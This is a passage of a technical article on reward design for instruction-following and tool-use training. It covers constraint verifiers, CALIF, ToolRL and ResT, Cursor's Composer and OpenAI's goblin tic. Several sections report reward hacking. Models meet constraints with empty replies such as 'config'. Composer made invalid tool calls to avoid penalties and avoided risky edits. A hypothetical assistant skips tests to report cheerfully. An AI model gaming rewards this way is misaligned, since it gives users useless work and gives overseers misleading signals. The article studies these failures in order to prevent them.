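$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score. With one constraint worth 1, a good reply that follows the constraint gets a reward of 2, a poor reply that follows it gets 0.5, and a reply that doesn't follow it gets 0, regardless of quality.

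| Test | Before training | Verifier only | Verifier and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The mixed reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval but kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The mixed run also used 8 responses per prompt instead of 16. Its scores come from step 1,100, while runs typically lasted about 2,000 steps, so some of the missing gain may be due to shorter training.

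The formula can still favour a poor reply when a prompt has several constraints. With four constraints worth 1 each, a poor reply that meets all of them earns 3.5, while a good reply that meets two earns 3. When every response in a group meets every constraint, the reward model's score alone determines which ones training reinforces, so any bias towards length or lists has its full effect within the user's limits.

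### What the verifier leaves out

Frontier models can also satisfy a constraint with a response of little use. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request with the added constraint that the response contain exactly five numbers. The whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passes the check. Three model judges gave it an average of 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer without the constraint. Across the frontier models tested, higher constraint scores tended to go with lower quality.

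They found the same pattern in the open OLMo 3 family. In all three pairs of published checkpoints, the version after reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers than the version before it. The reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so the constraint reward may not be the only cause.

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the reward lacks. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the response. The ideal response is probable given both $x$ and $c$:

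$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x, y) \cdot p(y \mid x)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to" and lets us omit the denominator in Bayes' rule, which is the same for every response. The best response therefore maximises $\log p(c \mid x,y) + \log p(y \mid x)$. The first term measures whether the response meets the constraints, and IF-RLVR uses the verifier in its place. The second measures how natural the response would be if the user had made the request without constraints, and IF-RLVR has no substitute for it. The response "No. 0 1 2 3 4," meets the constraints but would be an extremely improbable answer to the request without them.

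To estimate the second term, they use the reference model from before reinforcement learning. They take the average log-probability per token of the response, given only the request:

$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The method departs from Bayes' rule by averaging over tokens instead of using the total, but it couldn't work otherwise. Suppose a full explanation has 100 tokens at −1.5 each and an empty reply has one token at −6. The totals are −150 and −6, so the exact formula ranks the empty reply higher, while averaging ranks the full explanation higher.

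### A band of likelihood

When Yoon and colleagues added a small reward bonus that grew with this likelihood, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to write long, repetitive text, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Their method, CALIF, instead rewards likelihood only within a band.

Before training, the reference model writes one response to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. Both get a likelihood score given the request alone. The constrained response sets the floor $\ell_0$ and the unconstrained one sets the ceiling $\ell_1$. If $r$ is the share of constraints that a new response satisfies, its reward is

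$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[r>0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.1 in the main runs. A response below the floor keeps its constraint reward but gets no bonus, because it fits the request less well than the reference model's own attempt. A response above the ceiling gets 0, because text more predictable than an ordinary answer is probably repetitive. If sampling puts the floor above the ceiling, responses up to the ceiling keep $r$ and the rest get 0. The method needs no judge and at most one extra pass through the reference model per response.

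These are the results for the 1.7B model on IFBench. Quality is a score from 1 to 10 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Log-likelihood | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only (IF-RLVR) | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Band without a floor | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
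| Band without a ceiling | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Removing the floor brought back the short, empty replies, and removing the ceiling allowed longer, lower-quality ones. A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute because, at a coefficient of 0.05, quality stayed at 3.98 but constraint satisfaction rose only to 23.00.

CALIF preserved quality at every bonus from 0.001 to 1.0. Standardisation may explain this, because it cancels the size of the bonus in any group where every response satisfies the constraints.

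### CALIF's results

Yoon and colleagues trained the 1.7B and 4B Qwen3 models, each with and without a reasoning stage, and Tülu 3 8B. They used about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints. The averages over the five settings are:

| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

The sample replies illustrate the lower quality after IF-RLVR. In one example, the task was to explain what a Python function does without using any word more than five times. The untrained model explained the function in three sentences and obeyed the limit. After IF-RLVR, the model replied only "config". Another task was to define four musical forms, using "!?!?" in place of bullet points. After IF-RLVR, the model listed the four names without defining them, while the CALIF model defined each one.

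On prompts where a model failed the constraint before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points with IF-RLVR and 0.28 with CALIF. This comparison probably favors CALIF, which passed fewer constraints in total and may have learned mainly the easier ones. The prompts that a model passed both before and after training give a fairer comparison, because the model could already meet those constraints. Quality there fell by 1.26 points with IF-RLVR and rose by 0.01 with CALIF. The difficulty of the constraints therefore can't explain why IF-RLVR replaced compliant answers with worse compliant ones.

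### Code checks and model judgement together

Another way to stop empty replies is to include constraints that an empty reply can't meet. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) separates hard constraints on length, format and keywords from soft ones such as style and content. A program checks the hard constraints, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judges the soft ones. Each check gives 1 only if the response meets every constraint of its kind, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

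This is also a working example of a style target stated in the prompt. The judge checks for the style that the instruction asks for, rather than rewarding one style everywhere.

The first two result columns below show how often each method picked the response that followed the instruction better. This test shares the name IFBench with one by Pyatkin and colleagues but is unrelated to it. The last two columns give scores for Tülu 3 after fine-tuning and then training with each method. CFBench covers a wide range of constraints.

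| Verification | Hard constraints | Soft constraints | IFEval after training | CFBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| Both (VerIF) | 61.3% | 48.1% | 84.5 | 72.0 |

A pass-or-fail check often gives both responses the same verdict, which probably explains why several accuracies are below the 50% expected from guessing. The model judge was especially weak on keywords and length, so developers shouldn't rely on one to enforce a word limit. Training with code alone gave the worst results, probably because about 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft.

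VerIF didn't reduce chat quality the way IF-RLVR did. The Tülu model's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, while the score of a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 slipped from 16.6 to 15.5. The Tülu result isn't directly comparable with the fall from 33.5 to 21.3 under IF-RLVR, because Peng and colleagues started from an earlier version of the model that had not been through preference training. Its lower starting score left more room for improvement and less for decline.

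Peng and colleagues ran the judge on eight GPUs, and scoring still took about 80% of each training step's time. A 7B judge trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts ran on one GPU and brought the Tülu model to 80.0 on IFEval. They acknowledge that the method inherits the biases of model judges. When they used only the model judge, the training reward rose faster than with code checks, possibly because the policy could exploit the judge more easily.

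### How far to trust the quality scores

The evidence that IF-RLVR damages answers comes largely from model judges, whose reliability is in doubt. Yoon and colleagues prompted their judge to look for thorough coverage and originality, so a short answer may lose points even when it is all the user needs. IF-RLVR cut the 1.7B model's replies from 485 to 152 tokens, and a judge biased toward length would score them lower for that alone.

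Taste can't account for the whole effect, because the reply "config" doesn't explain a function. Three benchmarks with specific criteria also support the finding, although many of these criteria need a model judge too. On these benchmarks, CALIF improved on the untrained model in 40 of 45 comparisons, and IF-RLVR in only 14. In direct comparisons on IFBench, CALIF's replies won 78% of the time, with each pair judged in both orders and ties counted as half a win. The judge was again GPT-5.6 Sol, so any bias in the quality scores would also affect this result, and human ratings would be stronger evidence.

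Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with a judge that used the evaluation prompt to award the bonus. They tested two models, each with a weaker and a stronger judge. The judge's bonus gave higher quality scores in three of the four comparisons, but CALIF satisfied more constraints in all four. The judge rewarded almost exactly what the test measures, which explains part of its lead in quality.

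A more practical objection is that CALIF raises constraint satisfaction by 7.7 points, while IF-RLVR raises it by 18. The difference is a real loss only to the extent that IF-RLVR's extra passes were useful replies. AdvancedIF, one of the three benchmarks, comes closest to measuring this because it reports the share of replies that meet every criterion in a rubric covering both the constraints and the answer. For Tülu 3 8B, that share was 27.7% before training, 28.4% after IF-RLVR and 32.9% after CALIF, so IF-RLVR's large gain in constraint satisfaction produced almost no increase in replies that met the whole rubric.

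IF-RLVR has an advantage when only form matters. It beat CALIF in only 4 of the 45 comparisons, and all four measured output format and length. If another program reads the replies and rejects malformed ones, a developer may reasonably prefer the stricter reward and check the content separately.

### Constraints that rule out a good answer

Some combinations of task and constraint allow no good reply. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, and a one-sentence summary in which each word begins with the next letter of the alphabet. Following such instructions inevitably lowers quality. But most of the failures above involved constraints that a good answer could have met. An answer can easily contain exactly five numbers, and the untrained model had already explained the Python function within the limit on repeated words.

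For prompts that really are incompatible, fixing the training data is better than fixing the reward. Peng and colleagues start with an existing response and have a model write constraints that the response already satisfies. This ensures that at least one reasonable answer meets all the constraints, which random pairing does not.

CALIF's floor offers less protection on these prompts because it comes from the reference model's own constrained reply. If that reply is nearly empty, its likelihood is low and other empty replies can earn the bonus. If the starting model already answers "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", the method would treat that answer as an acceptable minimum.

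A person given an impossible constraint might say that it can't be met, then answer the question and follow the constraint as closely as possible. A verifier gives that reply 0 for the constraint it breaks. To encourage such replies, a developer would have to mark the prompts with impossible constraints in advance and use a judge to score the replies to them instead.

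## Style rewards and tool calls

A style judge that respects the user's instructions can still do harm when a response contains a tool call. The judge scores how text reads to a person, who tolerates variation, but a program parses the tool call and needs the exact characters that the tool's definition requires. A reward for warmth or brevity can therefore suit the reply but be wrong for the tool call in the same rollout, and GRPO applies it to both.

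### A call to edit a file

Suppose the date function in the running example returns one day too few, and the coding assistant repairs it with this call:

```json
{"name": "edit_file", "arguments": {"path": "src/dates.py",
  "start_line": 41, "end_line": 41,
  "new_text": "    return (end - start).days + 1"}}
```

Several changes that would be harmless or welcome in a reply break the call:

| Change | In a reply | In the call |
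|---|---|---|
| Straight quotation marks become curly | Looks more polished | The parser rejects the call |
| "src/dates.py" becomes "the dates file" | Reads more naturally | The program finds no such file |
| The four spaces before "return" disappear | Makes no difference | Python rejects the edited file |
| "end_line" disappears because it repeats 41 | Removes a repetition | The call lacks a required argument |

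The program accepts some variation because the call is written in JSON, which allows the arguments in any order and extra spaces between them. But a rubric for tone doesn't specify which changes are safe.

People read some tool-call arguments. If a tool sends an email, the address must be exact and the body should be polite. Code comments and descriptions of changes are also written for people. A style reward therefore needs to distinguish text for people from text for programs, and a single call can contain both.

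### What the grader reads and which tokens get credit

A developer sets two scopes separately for a style reward. The grader scope is the part of the rollout that the judge reads. The credit scope is the set of tokens whose probabilities the resulting advantage raises or lowers.

| Grader reads | Credit goes to | Effect on the call |
|---|---|---|
| Prose and call | All tokens | Training can reinforce a call for how it looks |
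| Prose and call | Prose only | The call's look affects the prose's reward |
| Prose only | All tokens | The call's probability follows the reply's score |
| Prose only | Prose only | The style reward has no direct effect |

If the judge reads the whole response, including tool calls, and the style reward is applied to every token, the policy is pushed towards friendlier calls, and only the task reward counters this. Applying the style reward only to prose tokens avoids training the call's tokens on it directly. But the judge still reads the calls, so a good reply can lose reward because it follows an ugly call. The policy can also learn to write prose before a call that makes a prettier call more likely.

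The third combination arises when a developer sends only the final message to the judge and adds the score to GRPO's reward. Curly quotation marks in the tool call can't affect the score, because the judge's input doesn't include the call, but the call's tokens still get the reply's advantage. For tone, the fourth combination is the sensible default.

Limiting the credit scope requires a separate style advantage:

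$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{task}} + w_S\, m_{i,t}\, A_i^{\text{style}}$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is the loss mask, which is 1 if token $t$ of rollout $i$ is prose and 0 if it belongs to a call. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards before standardising them, so masking the call would remove the task reward as well as the style reward. GDPO standardises each reward separately, which gives the two advantages in the formula.

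### Forty tokens of prose, 160 of tool call

Suppose a rollout has a 160-token tool call followed by a 40-token reply, and the style judge reads only the reply. GRPO applies the style advantage to all 200 tokens, so 80% of the tokens it reinforces or discourages are ones the judge did not read.

Whether this changes the assistant's calls depends on how the call affects the reply. For a call $c$, the style term's average contribution to the update of the call's tokens is

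$$\mathbb{E}\big[A^{\text{style}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[A^{\text{style}} \mid c\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\Big]$$

If replies score equally well on average after every possible call, the inner expectation is a constant. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero under the policy, so the whole expression is zero and the style reward adds only noise to the call's update. In one batch, a call with the wrong line number might precede a warm reply and become more probable, but these chance effects cancel over many batches.

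Counting tokens overstates this noise, because most tokens in a call are predictable. In *ResT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that the average squared size of a token's update, measured on the scores that the model turns into probabilities, is $1-\sum_v p_v^2$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. A choice between two equally likely words gives 0.5, while a choice that the policy makes one way 99% of the time gives about 0.02. If every prose token contributed 0.5 and every call token 0.02, the 40 prose tokens would contribute 20 in total and the 160 call tokens about 3.2. The noise matters more where the policy is undecided, for example about which tool to use or which line to replace.

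If a tool call changes the text that follows, the style reward affects how often the assistant makes that call. Suppose the assistant can run the full test suite after its edit or skip it. If it runs the tests, it often has to report unrelated failures, and its replies average 0.5 for style. If it skips them, it can write a cheerful confirmation that averages 0.7. When the assistant runs the tests with probability $q$, the average style score is $0.7-0.2q$. If $q$ is the logistic function of a number $z$ that training adjusts, the slope of the average score with respect to $z$ is $-0.2\,q(1-q)$. This is negative for every $q$ between 0 and 1, so the style reward always pushes $q$ down. A reward for task success may not counteract this, because the edit is equally correct either way.

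The effect of a style score on a tool call also depends on their order. If the prose comes before the call, its style score is already fixed when the policy samples the call. The score then adds only noise to the call's update, even if warm plans tend to precede certain calls. In a rollout with several turns, a style score can therefore shift only the calls that come before the prose it grades.

### What a mask on the call removes

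Setting $m_{i,t}$ to 0 on the call removes the noise and the pull towards skipping the tests, but it also removes some influence that a developer may want. Suppose the assistant explains bugs more clearly after it has read the surrounding code. A reward for clarity would reinforce the call that reads the code, but a mask would limit the reward's effect to the wording of the explanation. A separate reward for accurate explanations, with credit to the calls that made them possible, would still reinforce reading the code without letting tone influence the calls.

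The mask doesn't isolate the call completely. The same weights produce both segments, so training on the prose can change later calls, and a style can spread to contexts that the reward never covered. The policy also conditions on any prose before a call when it generates the call.

Masking can accidentally change the strength of the style reward, because GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in a rollout. If a rollout has 200 tokens and masking leaves 40 prose tokens, dividing the style loss by 40 instead of 200 gives each prose token five times its original weight. A fair test of the mask has to use the same divisor in the runs with and without it.

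Developers should record the mask while the policy generates the rollout. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) explains that training loops already mask tool outputs because the policy didn't write them. Many loops convert the tokens to text to find the tool call, then convert the text back to tokens for training. The new sequence can differ from the original, because several token sequences can spell the same string, and a parsed call may come back with different spacing or argument order. The mask may then cover the wrong tokens, and the gradient applies to a sequence that the policy never sampled. Hugging Face recommends storing the sampled tokens and never rebuilding them from text.

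In its example, a calculator call for 2+2 takes 21 tokens, including markers. Only three of them are the expression 2+2, and a single token contains the closing quotation mark, two braces and a line break. A developer who wants to apply a style reward to the body of an email inside a call might likewise find that one token contains both the email's last full stop and the quotation mark that closes the argument.

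### Turns without prose

An agent often makes a tool call without writing anything to the user. Suppose four rollouts make the same correct edit. Three add a sentence of explanation and get style scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, and the fourth contains only the call. If the training program enters the missing score as 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. The fourth rollout then gets a style advantage of −1.44, even though its edit is correct.

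| Rollout | Advantage if the missing score is 0 | Advantage if the score is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Style score 0.6 | 0.29 | −0.58 |
| Style score 0.6 | 0.29 | −0.58 |
| Style score 0.8 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| Call only | −1.44 | 0 |

The fourth rollout has no prose, so without a mask the whole penalty falls on the tokens of a correct tool call. Training would also teach the assistant to add a remark to every call. The false zero also gives the two weakest explanations a positive advantage.

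The program should record the tool call's style score as missing. It then computes the mean and standard deviation from the three real scores and gives the fourth rollout a style advantage of 0. If fewer than two rollouts have a score, it omits the style term for the group. Leaving the style score out of a summed reward doesn't work, because adding nothing is the same as adding 0. Filling the gap with the mean of the real scores gives the call an advantage of 0, but it also shrinks the standard deviation, which stretches the other advantages to −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41.

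Missing scores create a different problem if the policy can use them to avoid a penalty. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how this happened when Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, on interactions with users. Cursor initially discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Its editing rate fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

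The developer should decide in advance which turns need prose. An intermediate tool call that needs no explanation should get no style score, but a missing final reply should get a 0. Even on turns where prose is optional, a policy can gain by writing nothing if its explanation would have scored below the group's average.

*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) deals with the reverse case, in which a reward for tool calls doesn't apply to a direct answer. Its method doesn't update the policy on examples that call for a direct answer. Because this exclusion depends on the training example and not on the policy's output, the policy can't exploit it.

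### Length penalties that count the call

A length penalty on the whole rollout has the same problem of scope. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 per token. Halving the 40-token reply reduces the penalty by 0.02, while halving the 160-token call reduces it by 0.08, so the assistant gains four times as much from halving the call. It could shorten the call usefully, for example by replacing one line instead of rewriting the function, but it could also drop arguments or new code that the edit needs.

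On a hard bug, every rollout in a group may fail. GRPO's standardisation then magnifies this penalty, even if it is small. If the replies are equally long, training favours truncated edits on the problems where the assistant may need longer ones.

Counting only prose avoids this, but the developer still has to handle turns without any. A bonus for replies under 50 tokens would give the model full marks for writing nothing. Here too, the developer should leave a turn unscored if it needs no prose.

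Tool calls take time and cost money, so a developer may want to limit them for reasons unrelated to style. Cursor's length penalty for Composer 2 weights thinking tokens, tool-call tokens, tool outputs and final-message tokens separately, and also counts calls and turns. Cursor reports that the model learned from penalties of this kind to make several calls in parallel, which saves turns without shortening any call's arguments.

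*ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims with visual tools, also treats the number of tool calls separately from length. One term penalises completions with too many tokens. A separate coefficient favours correct rollouts whose number of calls is close to the lowest in the group. Because this coefficient already discourages unnecessary calls, the length term could count only prose.

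### How ToolRL scores a call

Training for tool use typically compares a call with a reference instead of judging how it reads. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, use the format reward of 0 or 1 and the correctness reward of −3 to 3 that also appear in the GDPO experiments. For a single reference call with $n$ arguments, the correctness reward is

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6\cdot\frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{2+n} - 3$$

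The first part measures the overlap between the predicted and reference tool names, and the second measures the overlap between their argument names. Each overlap is the number of names in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The third part counts the argument values that match exactly. For the edit of the date function, $n$ is 4, so the reward is the sum of the three parts minus 3.

The sum can give a high reward to a call that uses the wrong tool. Liu, Yin and colleagues avoid this by checking the parts in order. A call gets 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if all its argument names are also right, and the last 0.3 if every value is right as well. The next table applies the formulas to the example.

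| Call | ToolRL, −3 to 3 | MATCH, 0 to 1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different "new_text" | 2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| "end_line" missing | 1.75 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Same arguments, wrong tool | 2 | 0 | 0 |

ToolRL's formula gives more reward for sending the right arguments to the wrong tool than for omitting one argument. Liu, Yin and colleagues reached 72.19% on API-Bank with their ordered reward, 65.33% with ToolRL's and 64.82% with an exact-match reward. All three runs also selected training examples to suit the policy's current ability. Without this selection, the ordered reward's lead over ToolRL's fell to 2.4 points (66.67% to 64.32%). MATCH also has no penalty for calls beyond those in the reference, which would be risky for an agent whose tools can delete files.

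All three rewards require exact values, which suits a path or a line number but is too strict for free text. If the assistant's new line has a different but accurate comment, the whole value counts as wrong. A test suite could check whether the code works, and a style judge could legitimately grade the comment.

### What changed when ToolRL's reward changed

Qian and colleagues tested variations of their reward on three small models. The table gives overall accuracy on version 3 of the Berkeley leaderboard.

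| Reward | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.20% | 52.98% | 44.10% |
| Equal maximum for format and correctness | 39.47% | 51.76% | 42.47% |
| Abrupt shift from format to correctness | 38.85% | 50.66% | 41.33% |
| Gradual shift from format to correctness | 45.71% | 53.81% | 46.85% |
| Credit only if all calls match exactly | 36.72% | 51.40% | 35.95% |
| Added bonus for longer thinking | 33.23% | 48.89% | 44.98% |

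Partial credit helped all three models, probably because complete matches were too rare at first for the models to learn much from them. Giving the format reward the same maximum as the correctness reward lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on the smallest model and by less than 2 points on the others.

With equal maximums, the smallest model's rate of correctly declining to call an irrelevant tool fell to 16.44%, from 56.44% with the original reward. A developer who checks only whether calls are well formed would miss this drop, because the model's accuracy on an offline test of call structure was 78.56%, compared with 77.96% for the original reward. With credit only for exact matches, the model correctly declined 12.24% of the time.

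The thinking bonus is the closest of these tests to a style reward with a narrow grader scope. It increased with the length of the model's thinking, up to 512 tokens, and didn't count the tool call. GRPO still applied it to every token, including those in the call. The smallest model's rate of declining irrelevant tools fell to 4.52%, and its score for call structure fell to 70.58%, but Llama improved slightly overall.

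This result shows that leaving the tool call out of a score doesn't protect the call. It doesn't show how much a mask would have helped, because longer thinking can change the call that follows even if the bonus gives no credit to the call itself. Qian and colleagues also raised the target length gradually during training, but accuracy was lower than with the original reward on all three models.

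### ResT gives regions different weights

ResT weights each token's advantage by the token's type (format tag, tool name, argument or reasoning), whereas a mask only keeps or removes the advantage. The more predictable types start with higher weights. During training, ResT lowers the weight on format tags and raises the weights on arguments and reasoning. It rescales the weights to average 1 over each response.

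The training reward comes from matching the call against a reference, so concentrating credit on the call makes sense. With a style reward, the same weights would shift credit from the prose to the names and arguments in the call, where a style reward is least appropriate.

Lin and colleagues compared ResT with GRPO and removed parts of the method in turn. These are its results on API-Bank:

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
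|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.65% | 65.33% | 66.50% |
| ResT | 64.99% | 68.68% | 70.69% |
| ResT with constant weights | 61.14% | 67.84% | 65.83% |
| ResT without updates to reasoning | 62.98% | 64.49% | 66.33% |

ResT beat GRPO at every size, but with constant weights it beat GRPO only on the 4B model. The changing schedule therefore seems to matter more than the initial weights. The paper presents the weighting as a way to reduce noise without bias. But unequal weights generally also change the average update, because they count some of the policy's choices more than others.

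None of the works cited here compares a style reward on all tokens with the same reward on prose alone. The closest test is in the last row of the table, though it reverses the roles by rewarding the call and masking the reasoning. Masking the reasoning lowered scores by 2.0 to 4.4 points and eliminated ResT's lead over GRPO. Evidently the call reward needs to update the reasoning before the call as well, so a strict rule that each reward may update only the segment it grades would be a mistake for call rewards, even if it works for tone.

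### AWPO decides when to use a judge

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AWPO*, add a model judge to a call-matching reward. The judge gives the reasoning a score from 0 to 1 for coherence, logic, completeness and factual accuracy. For each group of rollouts, AWPO calculates one standardised advantage from the matching reward and another from the sum of the two rewards, then combines them:

$$A = d\,\big[(1-w)\,A^{\text{out}} + w\,A^{\text{mix}}\big], \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{mix}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}+\sigma_{\text{mix}}}$$

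Here $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{mix}}$ are the standard deviations of the matching reward and the summed reward, and $d$ gives more weight to groups of medium difficulty. AWPO sets $w$ to 0 when the group's average matching reward has reached the peak or when $w$ would exceed a cap.

The formula gives the judge more influence when the matching reward varies less. If every call in a group earns the same matching reward, $w$ is close to 1, so any cap below 1 excludes the judge. This prevents the judge from deciding the whole update when the calls are equally bad, but the method also can't use the judge in some of the groups where, according to the paper, extra guidance would help most.

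AWPO was more accurate than a version that used the summed reward alone. On multi-turn tasks in the Berkeley leaderboard, the 4B model scored 52.12% with AWPO and 48.12% with the summed reward, close to its 48.00% before training. The 8B model scored 40.50% with AWPO and 38.12% with the summed reward, and the 1.7B model scored 18.62% and 15.50%. The summed-reward version kept AWPO's difficulty weights and adjustable clipping range, so these differences measure the effect of mixing the advantages.

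AWPO adjusts how much each group relies on the judge, but it doesn't limit which tokens get the credit, so the tokens in a tool call also receive the advantage from the reasoning score. This is reasonable because good reasoning should lead to better calls. A score for tone is less closely related to the call, and AWPO's gate wouldn't stop it from affecting the call's tokens.

### Credit for each call

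A rollout with several tool calls needs finer-grained credit than a single reward for the final answer, because a correct search can precede a wrong answer. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, train a model to score each call. For the training data, DeepSeek-R1 labels a call 1 if it is necessary and well executed, and 0 otherwise. About 10,000 labelled rollouts were enough to train a useful scorer with 3 billion parameters.

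During reinforcement learning, each tool call's score is applied at the last token of that call, and earlier tokens, but not later ones, also receive some of the credit. The final answer's reward applies to the whole rollout. In the GRPO version, the call scores have a weight of only 0.01.

Ma and colleagues found that standardising all the call scores in a group together taught the model to make fewer calls. They therefore compare first calls only with other first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on. If a rollout stops after two calls, they leave it out of the average for third calls instead of giving the absent call a score of 0.

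With GRPO, the call scores raised average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks from 42.33% to 43.49% for a 3B model and from 46.90% to 48.62% for a 7B model. A developer could handle style similarly by comparing explanations only with others at the same stage of a rollout, then applying the advantage only to that stage's prose.

### Style feedback in Composer

Cursor's reports come closest to describing style training for a commercial coding agent. In Composer 2's training, a long rollout can consist of several contexts joined by summaries, and Cursor applies the final reward to every token the model writes in the chain. If that reward includes the rewards for coding style and communication, they also affect the model's tool calls.

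Cursor also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because the division magnifies small differences in behaviour when every rollout in a group is equally correct. Omitting it weakens a style reward's effect on the tool calls in those groups, but the reward still applies to the same tokens.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more local method for the next model. In a rollout of hundreds of thousands of tokens, a final reward gives little information about which turn contained a bad call or a confusing explanation. Cursor therefore takes the following steps:

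1. It selects a message that could have been better and writes a short hint, such as a list of the available tools.
2. It inserts the hint just before that message and calculates the model's token probabilities with the hint present.
3. It trains the model without the hint to move towards those probabilities, for that turn only.
4. It continues to apply the ordinary reward to the whole rollout.

Cursor used this method for both coding style and communication. A turn that needs no correction gets no hint, so the developer doesn't have to give it a style score. But a whole turn is a coarse unit for assigning credit if it contains both prose and a tool call. A hint to sound warmer could also change the probabilities of the call's tokens, and training would copy those changes unless a mask excluded those tokens. Cursor doesn't report how much the method contributed to Composer 2.5's results.

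## Two cases from deployed models: goblins and sycophancy

A mask limits a style reward to certain tokens, but a developer can also limit the reward to certain prompts, for example by rewarding a playful tone only when the user has chosen a playful assistant. OpenAI did this for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, and a habit the reward favoured then appeared in conversations that didn't use that personality.

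### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

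Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. This setting added a system prompt (instructions that the model receives before the conversation) that described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and instructed it to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

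A playful prompt could produce some of that difference without any special training. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs with and without creature words that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That figure counts datasets, not responses, and OpenAI doesn't report how large the difference in score was. A small difference could have been enough to reinforce the creature words if the training algorithm standardises rewards as GRPO does.

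### Two routes out of the Nerdy prompt

This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, unlike the style rewards that apply regardless of the prompt. But as creature words became more common with the Nerdy prompt during training, they also increased without it, by nearly the same relative proportion. For example, if mentions had risen from 1% to 4% of responses with the prompt, a matching rise without it would be from 0.01% to 0.04%.

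One explanation is that the policy uses the same weights under every prompt. Suppose a response contains a creature word with probability $p$, which is the logistic function of a score that depends on the prompt. If training adds the same amount $\delta$ to the score under every prompt, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\delta}} \approx p\,e^{\delta} \quad \text{when } p \text{ and } p\,e^{\delta} \text{ are small}$$

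A change shared across prompts therefore multiplies a rare word's frequency by about the same factor under each one, which is the pattern OpenAI saw. A change confined to the Nerdy prompt would not have affected the word's frequency in responses generated without that prompt.

The habit can also spread through training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes the tic more common in rollouts, and developers then reuse some of those rollouts in supervised fine-tuning, which reinforces the tic. A later model can therefore pick up the habit even if the developer has dropped the original reward. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

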